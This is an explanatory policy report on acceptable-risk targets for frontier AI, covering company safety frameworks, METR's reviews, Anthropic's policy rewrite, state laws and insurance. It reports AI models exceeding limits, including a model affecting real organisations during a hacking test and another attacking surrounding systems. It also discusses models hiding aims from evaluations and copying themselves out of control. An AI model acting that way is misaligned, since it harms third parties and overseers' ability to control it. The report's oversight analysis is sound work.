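The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and its usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic completed its August risk report before reviewing the records of those runs. The 21% rate does not apply to ordinary use, but it was high enough to show up in 43 runs, which is a reason to have several organisations test a model in different ways.

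Anthropic also argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably need many attempts, that many of these would happen where the company is watching, and that a single detection would be enough to start a response. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of 20 attempts is 99%. The argument is strong for harms that take many steps, as in the debate-based safety case described earlier, but weak for harm that takes only one step, where the chance of detection is just 20%. It also fails if the same blind spot in the company's monitoring could hide all 20 attempts.

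The August report recognises part of this difficulty by separately treating irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic thinks it would probably still prevent a catastrophe in such cases. Mowshowitz was not convinced. He also objected to the argument from many attempts because staff already see and tolerate some misbehaviour by models, so they would have to recognise that a dangerous attempt was different.

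### METR's reviews

An outside reviewer can look for mistakes that a company's own staff might miss. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and has usually agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it too weak.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate February report on Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was unsure about a central claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. One reason was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It did not accept that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to the previous model for that model's good behaviour to be strongly reassuring.

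METR also objected that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim. This problem applies to any safety case, because a company without such a criterion can judge any number of incidents compatible with low risk. A tolerable rate already includes a criterion, but for a claim about a catastrophe, someone has to write one in advance, such as "We will withdraw this claim if a model ever disables a safeguard without instructions."

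METR was more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research and development (R&D), which covers the danger that AI speeds up technical progress faster than society can manage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate for the "very low" rating. Anthropic's standard tests had become too easy for its models, so its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "<50%", so employees who thought the chance was 49% and employees who thought it was zero would have given the same answer.

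Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. After learning that one of the five had never directly answered the question, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It also thought the survey's title and wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. METR had its own reason to distrust such surveys, because in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

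The argument also had a gap. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because AI could not yet fully automate research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, and that the speedup alone could create the dangers Anthropic feared.

Anthropic told METR that the employee in question "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey and make other revisions, so it dropped this objection and a minor one from the second version of its review, but kept its other criticisms. The August report added a test of whether models can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, and Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Unlike the survey, this test gives outsiders a figure to track.

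METR agreed with the low rating only because it had other evidence. This included its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of research. The lack of reports is good evidence about the model's ability, since many customers would have tried to automate such work and success would have been hard to miss. In its sabotage review, METR also took some reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident. This is much weaker evidence, because bad behaviour is easier to miss than a research breakthrough, as the undiscovered January break-in shows.

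METR has continued to review Anthropic's reports. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold of automation doubling the pace of AI progress.

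For that work, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, which makes METR's judgment more valuable but harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

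## What AI company frameworks and laws aim for

AI companies are supposed to decide beforehand, in their frontier safety frameworks, how much risk would be too much. Without such a limit, an outside expert and a company can agree that a risk is low but have no way to settle whether it is low enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among their shared components. The companies therefore broadly agree on how to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but few of them explain how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

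### Numbers, words, outcomes and rivals

A company can state its goal as a number, a verbal standard such as "acceptable", a list of outcomes to prevent, or a comparison with its competitors. Most frameworks use more than one of these.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to a number. Under its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a model was fit for release if it answered "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. For loss of control, xAI used a test of honesty called MASK, on which the model had to lie less than half the time. Outsiders can check figures like these, which is a real advantage. But they are tolerable rates for a safeguard, and nobody can convert them into a chance of catastrophe. If attempts were independent, someone who rephrased a forbidden question 60 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from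 a model at xAI's limit.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network or the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, and identifies the abilities a model would need to cause them. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. Of the companies discussed here, Meta comes closest to a zero-catastrophe target. However, the word "uniquely" makes the commitment depend on other companies' products, because Meta's model would not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's released model already enables.

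OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a qualitative standard. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" ability in one of these areas until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "Critical" ability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises senior management, which decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

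OpenAI chose these areas partly because the harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is the reasoning behind a zero-catastrophe target. But the framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. Under the framework, OpenAI deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". It must also record why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. The record's usefulness depends on how specific those conditions are. METR similarly asked Anthropic what evidence would count against a claim of low risk.

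Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses the phrase "acceptable level". A model that reaches none of the company's capability thresholds automatically counts as acceptable. If it reaches a threshold for misuse, staff consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what similar events have happened before, and what other public models can already do. They also consider whether safeguards are proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". This resembles ALARP, the British rule described earlier, but does not require the company to keep spending until the cost is grossly out of proportion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, called the latest version an improvement but said it still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

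| Framework | Operative words | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries answered | Number, for a test |
| Meta, 2025 | "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe | Outcomes, with an implied comparison |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | "sufficiently minimize" | Verbal |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | "acceptable levels" | Verbal |
| Google DeepMind | "acceptable level" | Verbal, partly a comparison |

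Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has set one goal for the company and another for the industry.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Meta 22% for risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Almost all the others scored under 10%.

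A framework received some credit for describing in words how much risk the company would accept. It received more for attaching a probability to a scenario, for example "less than a 1% chance per year that our model helps someone release a dangerous virus". Full credit required numbers for both probability and severity, such as a limit on expected deaths. The rest of the mark depended on how the company had chosen its limit, including whether it had consulted the public or regulators and whether it had justified any departure from the norms of other industries.

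A company could score high by stating its tolerance clearly, even if it tolerated far too much risk. The grading also ranks numbers above words, which a company could dispute because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. That objection explains why companies left out numbers but not why they scored low, since they could have earned more credit with a clear description in words.

### The first "Critical" model

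In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is defined in words. A model meets the threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

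By 18 August OpenAI had also completed a two-week pause in some of its training, prompted partly by the Hugging Face break-in, and was holding back its largest planned run. It had begun monitoring its most capable models much more closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company also promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework*. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was lacking before the break-in because the company had underestimated the model.

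OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was "Critical" and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm to allow release.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development. The company slowed down at considerable cost, but it continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. Its defenders can argue that the halt never had to begin, because OpenAI did not determine that Astra was "Critical" until September and had the safeguards by then. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes OpenAI's practice of treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. On this stricter reading, the halt should have begun on 7 August and covered all further development until OpenAI had specified the safeguards.

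The evidence for "sufficiently" is also debatable. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the previous model. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors and restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills. These are large improvements, but there is no agreed limit for judging whether failing to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests is too often. OpenAI did not estimate the remaining chance of severe harm.

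### How Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy set out AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that had to be ready before a model reached the corresponding level of ability. Anthropic would pause if they were not ready. The goal concerned absolute risk, meaning the total risk from Anthropic's models, regardless of what its competitors were doing.

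The commitment was never quite as firm as it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause that Anthropic kept in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later Anthropic broadened it to let itself relax its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

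Anthropic also loosened some requirements when it was close to having to meet them. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its third-level security had to stop, and it brought that level into force the same month. It reasoned that the danger from weapons came mainly from many people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but the sixth question about tolerated rates, whether somebody relaxed the limit, was meant to identify changes timed like this one.

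In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. The first is a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have given unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The second reason is a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation. The third is that Anthropic has come to doubt that one company can provide the strongest safeguards alone, and it cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

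These reasons rest on an argument about collective action, where each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

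Williams and Freund report a further justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A building worker who hides a cut hand to protect a zero-accident record has the same kind of incentive. Removing the penalty may make a company more honest about danger, but it also removes the main consequence of finding danger.

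### Two columns of promises

The new policy places Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two are very different kinds of goal. For example, Anthropic recommends that every developer of AI that can automate research make a "strong argument" that no user, not even a team backed by a leading government, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with it. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive, and the AI itself. This recommendation is close to a zero-catastrophe target, though it has no number.

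Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of what its competitors do. It will fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' alignment, improve its search for jailbreaks and publish risk reports. These commitments are all activities, so Anthropic could complete them and still face an unacceptable risk. It writes that it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

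The company makes a stronger promise about weapons that already exist: it will maintain or improve its current safeguards against helping people make them. It also expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for the industry. The rewrite weakened promises about future models but did not lower any protection in place at the time.

Anthropic would still delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that meet its threshold for automating AI research. If it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. If every competitor at that level can make a strong argument, it will match their precautions before going ahead. Neither rule covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that prompted the rewrite. In such a race, Anthropic says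 only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

### What critics and supporters make of the change

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the rewrite but came to see it more favourably after comparing it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have left the promise in place and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its additional risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it better to admit the problem than to leave in place a promise that the company would not follow. They also value the risk reports and the roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic grades its progress.

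Critics reply that many people had understood the pause as binding, and that Anthropic benefited from their trust without correcting them. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without adding any transparency. Governments would also probably take notice if a leading company stopped work because it judged its own technology too dangerous. They can much more easily ignore a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies continuing. Williams and Freund accept this point, although they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

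They also argue that a company that considers the problem too large for any single developer should campaign hard for regulation. By that reasoning, which is Anthropic's own, they think it did not campaign hard enough. It could also have made more commitments that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a requirement that its board approve powerful models. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the model is highly capable and the company has withheld important information from the public version. In April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, gained the power to demand such a review in other cases, and in July Anthropic let the Trust keep that power.

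The collective-action argument is sound, but it justifies only an exception for cases in which a pause would make the world less safe, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic drew. The old policy had such an exception, though it was badly drafted and easy to miss in a footnote. Anthropic could have tightened it, for example by requiring an outside body to confirm that a dangerous competitor really existed. Instead it made continuing the default, so it no longer has to prove that a pause would do harm before deciding against one.

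### How small additions add up

Much of the dispute is about the difference between absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk one developer adds to what others already pose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI as a whole carries a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and ten developers adopt a rule that each may release a model if it raises the total risk by no more than a tenth. Each model adds to the risk from earlier ones.

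The first developer raises the total from 0.1% to 0.11% and passes its test. The next developer counts that 0.11% as part of the baseline, so it is allowed to add slightly more than the first did. After all ten have released a model, the total is 0.26%, and the next round of releases starts from there.

| Models released | Total chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.26% |
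| 20 | 0.67% |
| 30 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 12% |

All 50 models passed, and the risk grew more than a hundredfold. An absolute limit of 0.2% would have stopped the eighth model.

Much of the growth comes from letting the baseline rise. If the developers had always measured against the original 0.1%, each model could have added at most 0.01 percentage points, and the total after 50 models would have been 0.6%. Some frameworks fix the baseline when they define dangerous abilities. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares some abilities with what would be possible in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A company using a fixed date cannot call a model harmless merely because last year's models were nearly as dangerous. But the frameworks also let companies consider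 their competitors when deciding which safeguards are enough, so the baseline for safeguards can still move.

Judging each company by its marginal risk can mislead even if the total risk isn't growing. For example, ten companies might offer equally capable models with equally poor safeguards, when an attacker needs only one of them. Together, the ten companies might create a one in 1,000 risk of an attack each year. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another and the risk would stay the same, so each company could truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero.

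The best argument for marginal reasoning is that a company in this example that withdrew alone would give up its revenue and influence without protecting anyone. Its marginal risk is therefore a sensible guide to what it should do by itself, but a poor one to what society should accept, because only an agreement or a law covering all ten companies could remove the danger.

The argument is much weaker for AI systems that escape their developers' control. If ten companies each independently run a one-in-1,000 chance of this per year, the total yearly chance is about 1%, and a company that stops removes its own share. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. Staff may consider rivals' models when judging safeguards against misuse, but the corresponding rule for AI that automates research does not mention them. In both cases, though, it can be enough for Google DeepMind to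 secure its models as well as other companies do.

Companies have put different conditions on the use of marginal risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if it confirms the competitor's conduct, publicly admits the change, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. The last condition can allow a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90%, OpenAI could drop to 91% and still meet it, while letting through nine times as many dangerous requests as before. Only the condition about overall risk could then prevent the change, and OpenAI itself would decide whether that condition was met.

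Google DeepMind treats marginal risk as one factor among several and attaches no such conditions. Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve any risk report in which marginal risk is a major factor in the decision to proceed. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. That promise is the most useful of these conditions because a government can add up absolute risks from several companies, while their marginal risks may add up to almost nothing.

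### Where laws draw the line

Legislators have set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the companies did. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

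In its RAISE Act, New York's legislature originally set the figure at 100 people killed or seriously injured. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's and adopted its figure of 50. The European Union's AI Act refers to "systemic risk" instead of a death toll. The term covers large-scale effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

| Source | People harmed | Economic damage |
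|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic | No figure; threats to human existence or to global systems | No figure |
| European Union | No figure | No figure |

The collision near Reagan National Airport killed 67 people, enough to meet California's figure. Dozens of such accidents would be needed to reach OpenAI's. OpenAI uses the lower figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so it works with two definitions. That framework also covers different dangers from the *Preparedness Framework*, from which OpenAI had removed political persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The newer document, which is meant to meet the European rules, includes "harmful manipulation", but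 OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and lists no levels of risk for it.

By the definitions used earlier, an accident that kills 51 people might well count as an incident rather than a catastrophe, since a society can absorb it and learn from it. A low threshold is still sensible for a law that mainly requires companies to plan and disclose, because planning for smaller disasters takes little effort and may prevent larger ones. But the phrase "a single incident" leaves a gap. If criminals used a model to steal $10,000 from each of a million people, they would take $10 billion, but a lawyer could argue that no single theft came near the threshold.

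### Duties to report

Requiring developers to report incidents supports the goal of a tolerable rate, because regulators need to count incidents before they can judge the rate. California requires developers to tell its Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), New York's deadline is 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

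The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets incident-reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company that signs it must make a first report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

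These duties would produce only part of the data that precursor analysis needs. Most of California's categories require that somebody has died or been hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer has to interpret nearly every part of that description to decide whether to file a report. An agent that breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody may well fall outside it. American nuclear operators, by contrast, also report faults and disturbances that never came close to damaging a reactor core.

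California also requires large developers to send regular summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Officials who read these alongside the incident reports might notice a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if the company has already noticed it.

### Duties to prevent

The European code comes closest to a duty to prevent catastrophes. Companies that sign it must define criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, set measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. If a risk is not acceptable, they must strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it from the market, then assess the risk again.

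However, each company chooses its own criteria. A developer that called a one-in-100 yearly chance of disaster acceptable would have to justify the figure to European officials, but the code contains no number that would rule it out. In response to the requirement, OpenAI defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control. A model in the top cyber tier, for instance, can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. A regulator can use the tiers to identify dangerous models, but the tiers do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

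California's law is weaker on prevention. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and make no materially false statements about that risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Strict commitments are easier to violate than vague ones, so the law gives companies another reason to prefer "sufficiently minimize" to a number.

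The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This would have given them a duty to prevent catastrophe, though courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Later amendments removed this ban, and the law that takes effect in January 2027 relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

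Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check whether a company did what it promised, which the company would otherwise judge for itself, but they could not make a vague promise stricter. For example, OpenAI would have to define "sufficiently" before an auditor could check whether it had "sufficiently" minimised a risk.

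### Bills before Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

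The proposals differ in how they would control risk before a disaster. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the power to block a model would be its main preventive tool. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies do before selling a medicine. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for some unintended harm.

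Prior approval would shift the burden of proof to the developer. California's law lets a developer release a model unless doing so breaks the developer's own published rules, whereas the MONITOR Act would require it to persuade an official first. The official could also consider risk across the industry and refuse the eighth of the ten developers in the illustration above, even though its model added proportionally no more risk than the earlier ones. To do that consistently, the regulator would need an absolute limit, so it would have to specify how much risk is tolerable, which companies have so far described only in words such as "acceptable".

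Requiring approval could also delay useful models, including ones that help defend against attacks, and a slow process would be harder on small companies than on large ones. It would not address a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, unless the rules cover internal use. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act could fill that gap, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from being unable to rule out "Critical" ability in Astra to declaring it safe enough to release.

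## What insurance can and cannot price

Officials and developers can call a risk "acceptable" without saying how large it is, but an insurer has to quote a price and loses money if that price is too low. Insurance could therefore supply some of the numbers that company frameworks and laws leave out. Insurers have begun to price ordinary AI failures, but hardly any will insure the disasters that a zero-catastrophe target is meant to prevent.

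### Frequency and severity

Insurers estimate the frequency of claims separately from their severity, or cost per claim, and multiply the two to get the expected loss. They separate them because different precautions affect each. Safer wiring prevents fires, while sprinklers limit the damage. Similarly, a better AI agent makes fewer wrong refunds, while a $10 cap on refunds limits the cost of each mistake.

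The agent service described earlier loses $1 million a year to 10,000 incidents costing $100 each, and has a 1% yearly chance of a $200 million failure. An insurer could cover the small incidents for a little over $1 million a year. The large failure has an expected loss of $2 million a year, but an insurer would charge far more than that because it would need to keep $200 million on hand in case the failure happened that year.

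### Why pooling works, and when it fails

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect 100 claims costing $10 million in total. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is

$100,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $1 million

In almost every year, the insurer will therefore pay between $7 million and $13 million.

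Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance that one fault hits all of them at once. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer will pay either nothing or $1 billion. The standard deviation is

$1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $100 million

An insurer needs capital, which is money held to pay claims in bad years. European rules require enough to survive a one-in-200-year loss, which the insurer has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding in the coming year. Investors expect a return on that capital, and customers pay for it in their premiums. The table assumes a return of 10% a year and ignores running costs.

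| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $1 million | About $100 million |
| One-in-200-year loss | About $12.7 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per customer | About $1,025 | About $10,000 |

Customers in the second pool pay about ten times as much as those in the first, although each customer faces the same risk.

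Real losses usually fall between these extremes, but even a weak connection is enough to cause trouble. If every pair of policies had a correlation of just 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the losses always coincide, the standard deviation would rise from $1 million to $10 million. Selling more policies would barely help, because each new customer would share the same weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so the losses of an insurer with thousands of customers may depend mostly on those three companies' models.

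Competition can make the problem worse. An insurer that charged only $11 million in total to cover the shared failure would have a 90% chance of going a decade without a claim. During that time it would look well run and take customers from rivals that charged the $100 million they needed.

### What the usual protections leave out

The one-in-200 rule does not account for rarer losses. If the shared failure had a one-in-250 chance instead of one in 100, the one-in-200-year loss would be zero, and the rule on its own would require no capital for a disaster that could cost $1 billion. Supervisors can ask for more capital, but an insurer that only meets the standard may be unable to pay for the event its customers fear most.

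Insurers also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer can cover hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan because they rarely strike in the same year. This works less well for AI, since one faulty model could cause losses in both places at once.

Some reinsurers pass extreme risks on to investors through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends for AI. Investors receive a high rate of interest but lose their money if a disaster defined in advance occurs. Financial markets hold far more money than insurers do, but each bond covers only the sum investors paid for it, and somebody has to define the disaster precisely enough to settle whether it has happened.

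Most policies also have a limit on how much the insurer will pay and exclusions for kinds of loss it won't cover at all. Suppose a company has $200 million in assets and a $50 million policy, and its AI agent causes $2 billion of damage. The insurer and its reinsurers pay $50 million, and the company pays $200 million and goes bankrupt. The victims bear the remaining $1.75 billion of losses unless the government helps them.

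A policy limit also restricts the insurer's interest in safety. If the limit is $50 million, the insurer pays no more for a $10 billion disaster than for a $50 million one, so it has no more reason to prevent the larger one.

### Firms that cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. Trout (2025) explains why such a company takes too little care in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* In a hypothetical example, a developer worth $1 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve that chance and save the public an expected $50 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so the safeguard would save it an expected $500,000 a year. If the developer considers only its own money, it won't buy the safeguard.

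Insurance could correct this. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, and its premium reflected its risk, the safeguard would cut the premium by about $50 million a year and easily pay for itself. Lawmakers would have to require such a policy, because the developer would not voluntarily pay to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Trout cites evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care and that compulsory insurance can improve their conduct. The evidence comes from environmental accidents and includes Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling.

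The largest AI developers could pay the damages for most accidents. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, over 100 times the property damage threshold for a catastrophe in California's law. Anthropic has also promised to buy about $800 billion of computing power, so accident victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money. No developer could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars, and money could not compensate the people it killed.

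Insurance can also make companies more careless because somebody else will pay for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving the customer to pay part of each loss, inspecting the customer's precautions and charging more for dangerous behaviour. Trout argues that these efforts add little to safety for small, frequent product accidents, because companies already risk losing customers who get bad results. They could add much more for rare disasters that harm people who never chose the product, but insurers least want to cover those risks.

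Liability insurance covers accidents, and a criminal cannot buy it for an attack he intends to commit. An insurer could cover a developer whose model helped the criminal, but to set the premium it would have to estimate how many people will attempt such attacks, which is as hard for an insurer as for anyone else.

### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers took on AI risk without deciding to. Trout and colleagues found that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Insurers call this silent cover. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

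Insurers have since begun to withdraw from covering AI. In 2026, more than 60 American insurers applied to exclude AI from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. State officials have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because someone wrongly blamed an AI system. Other insurers have been more hesitant. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so.

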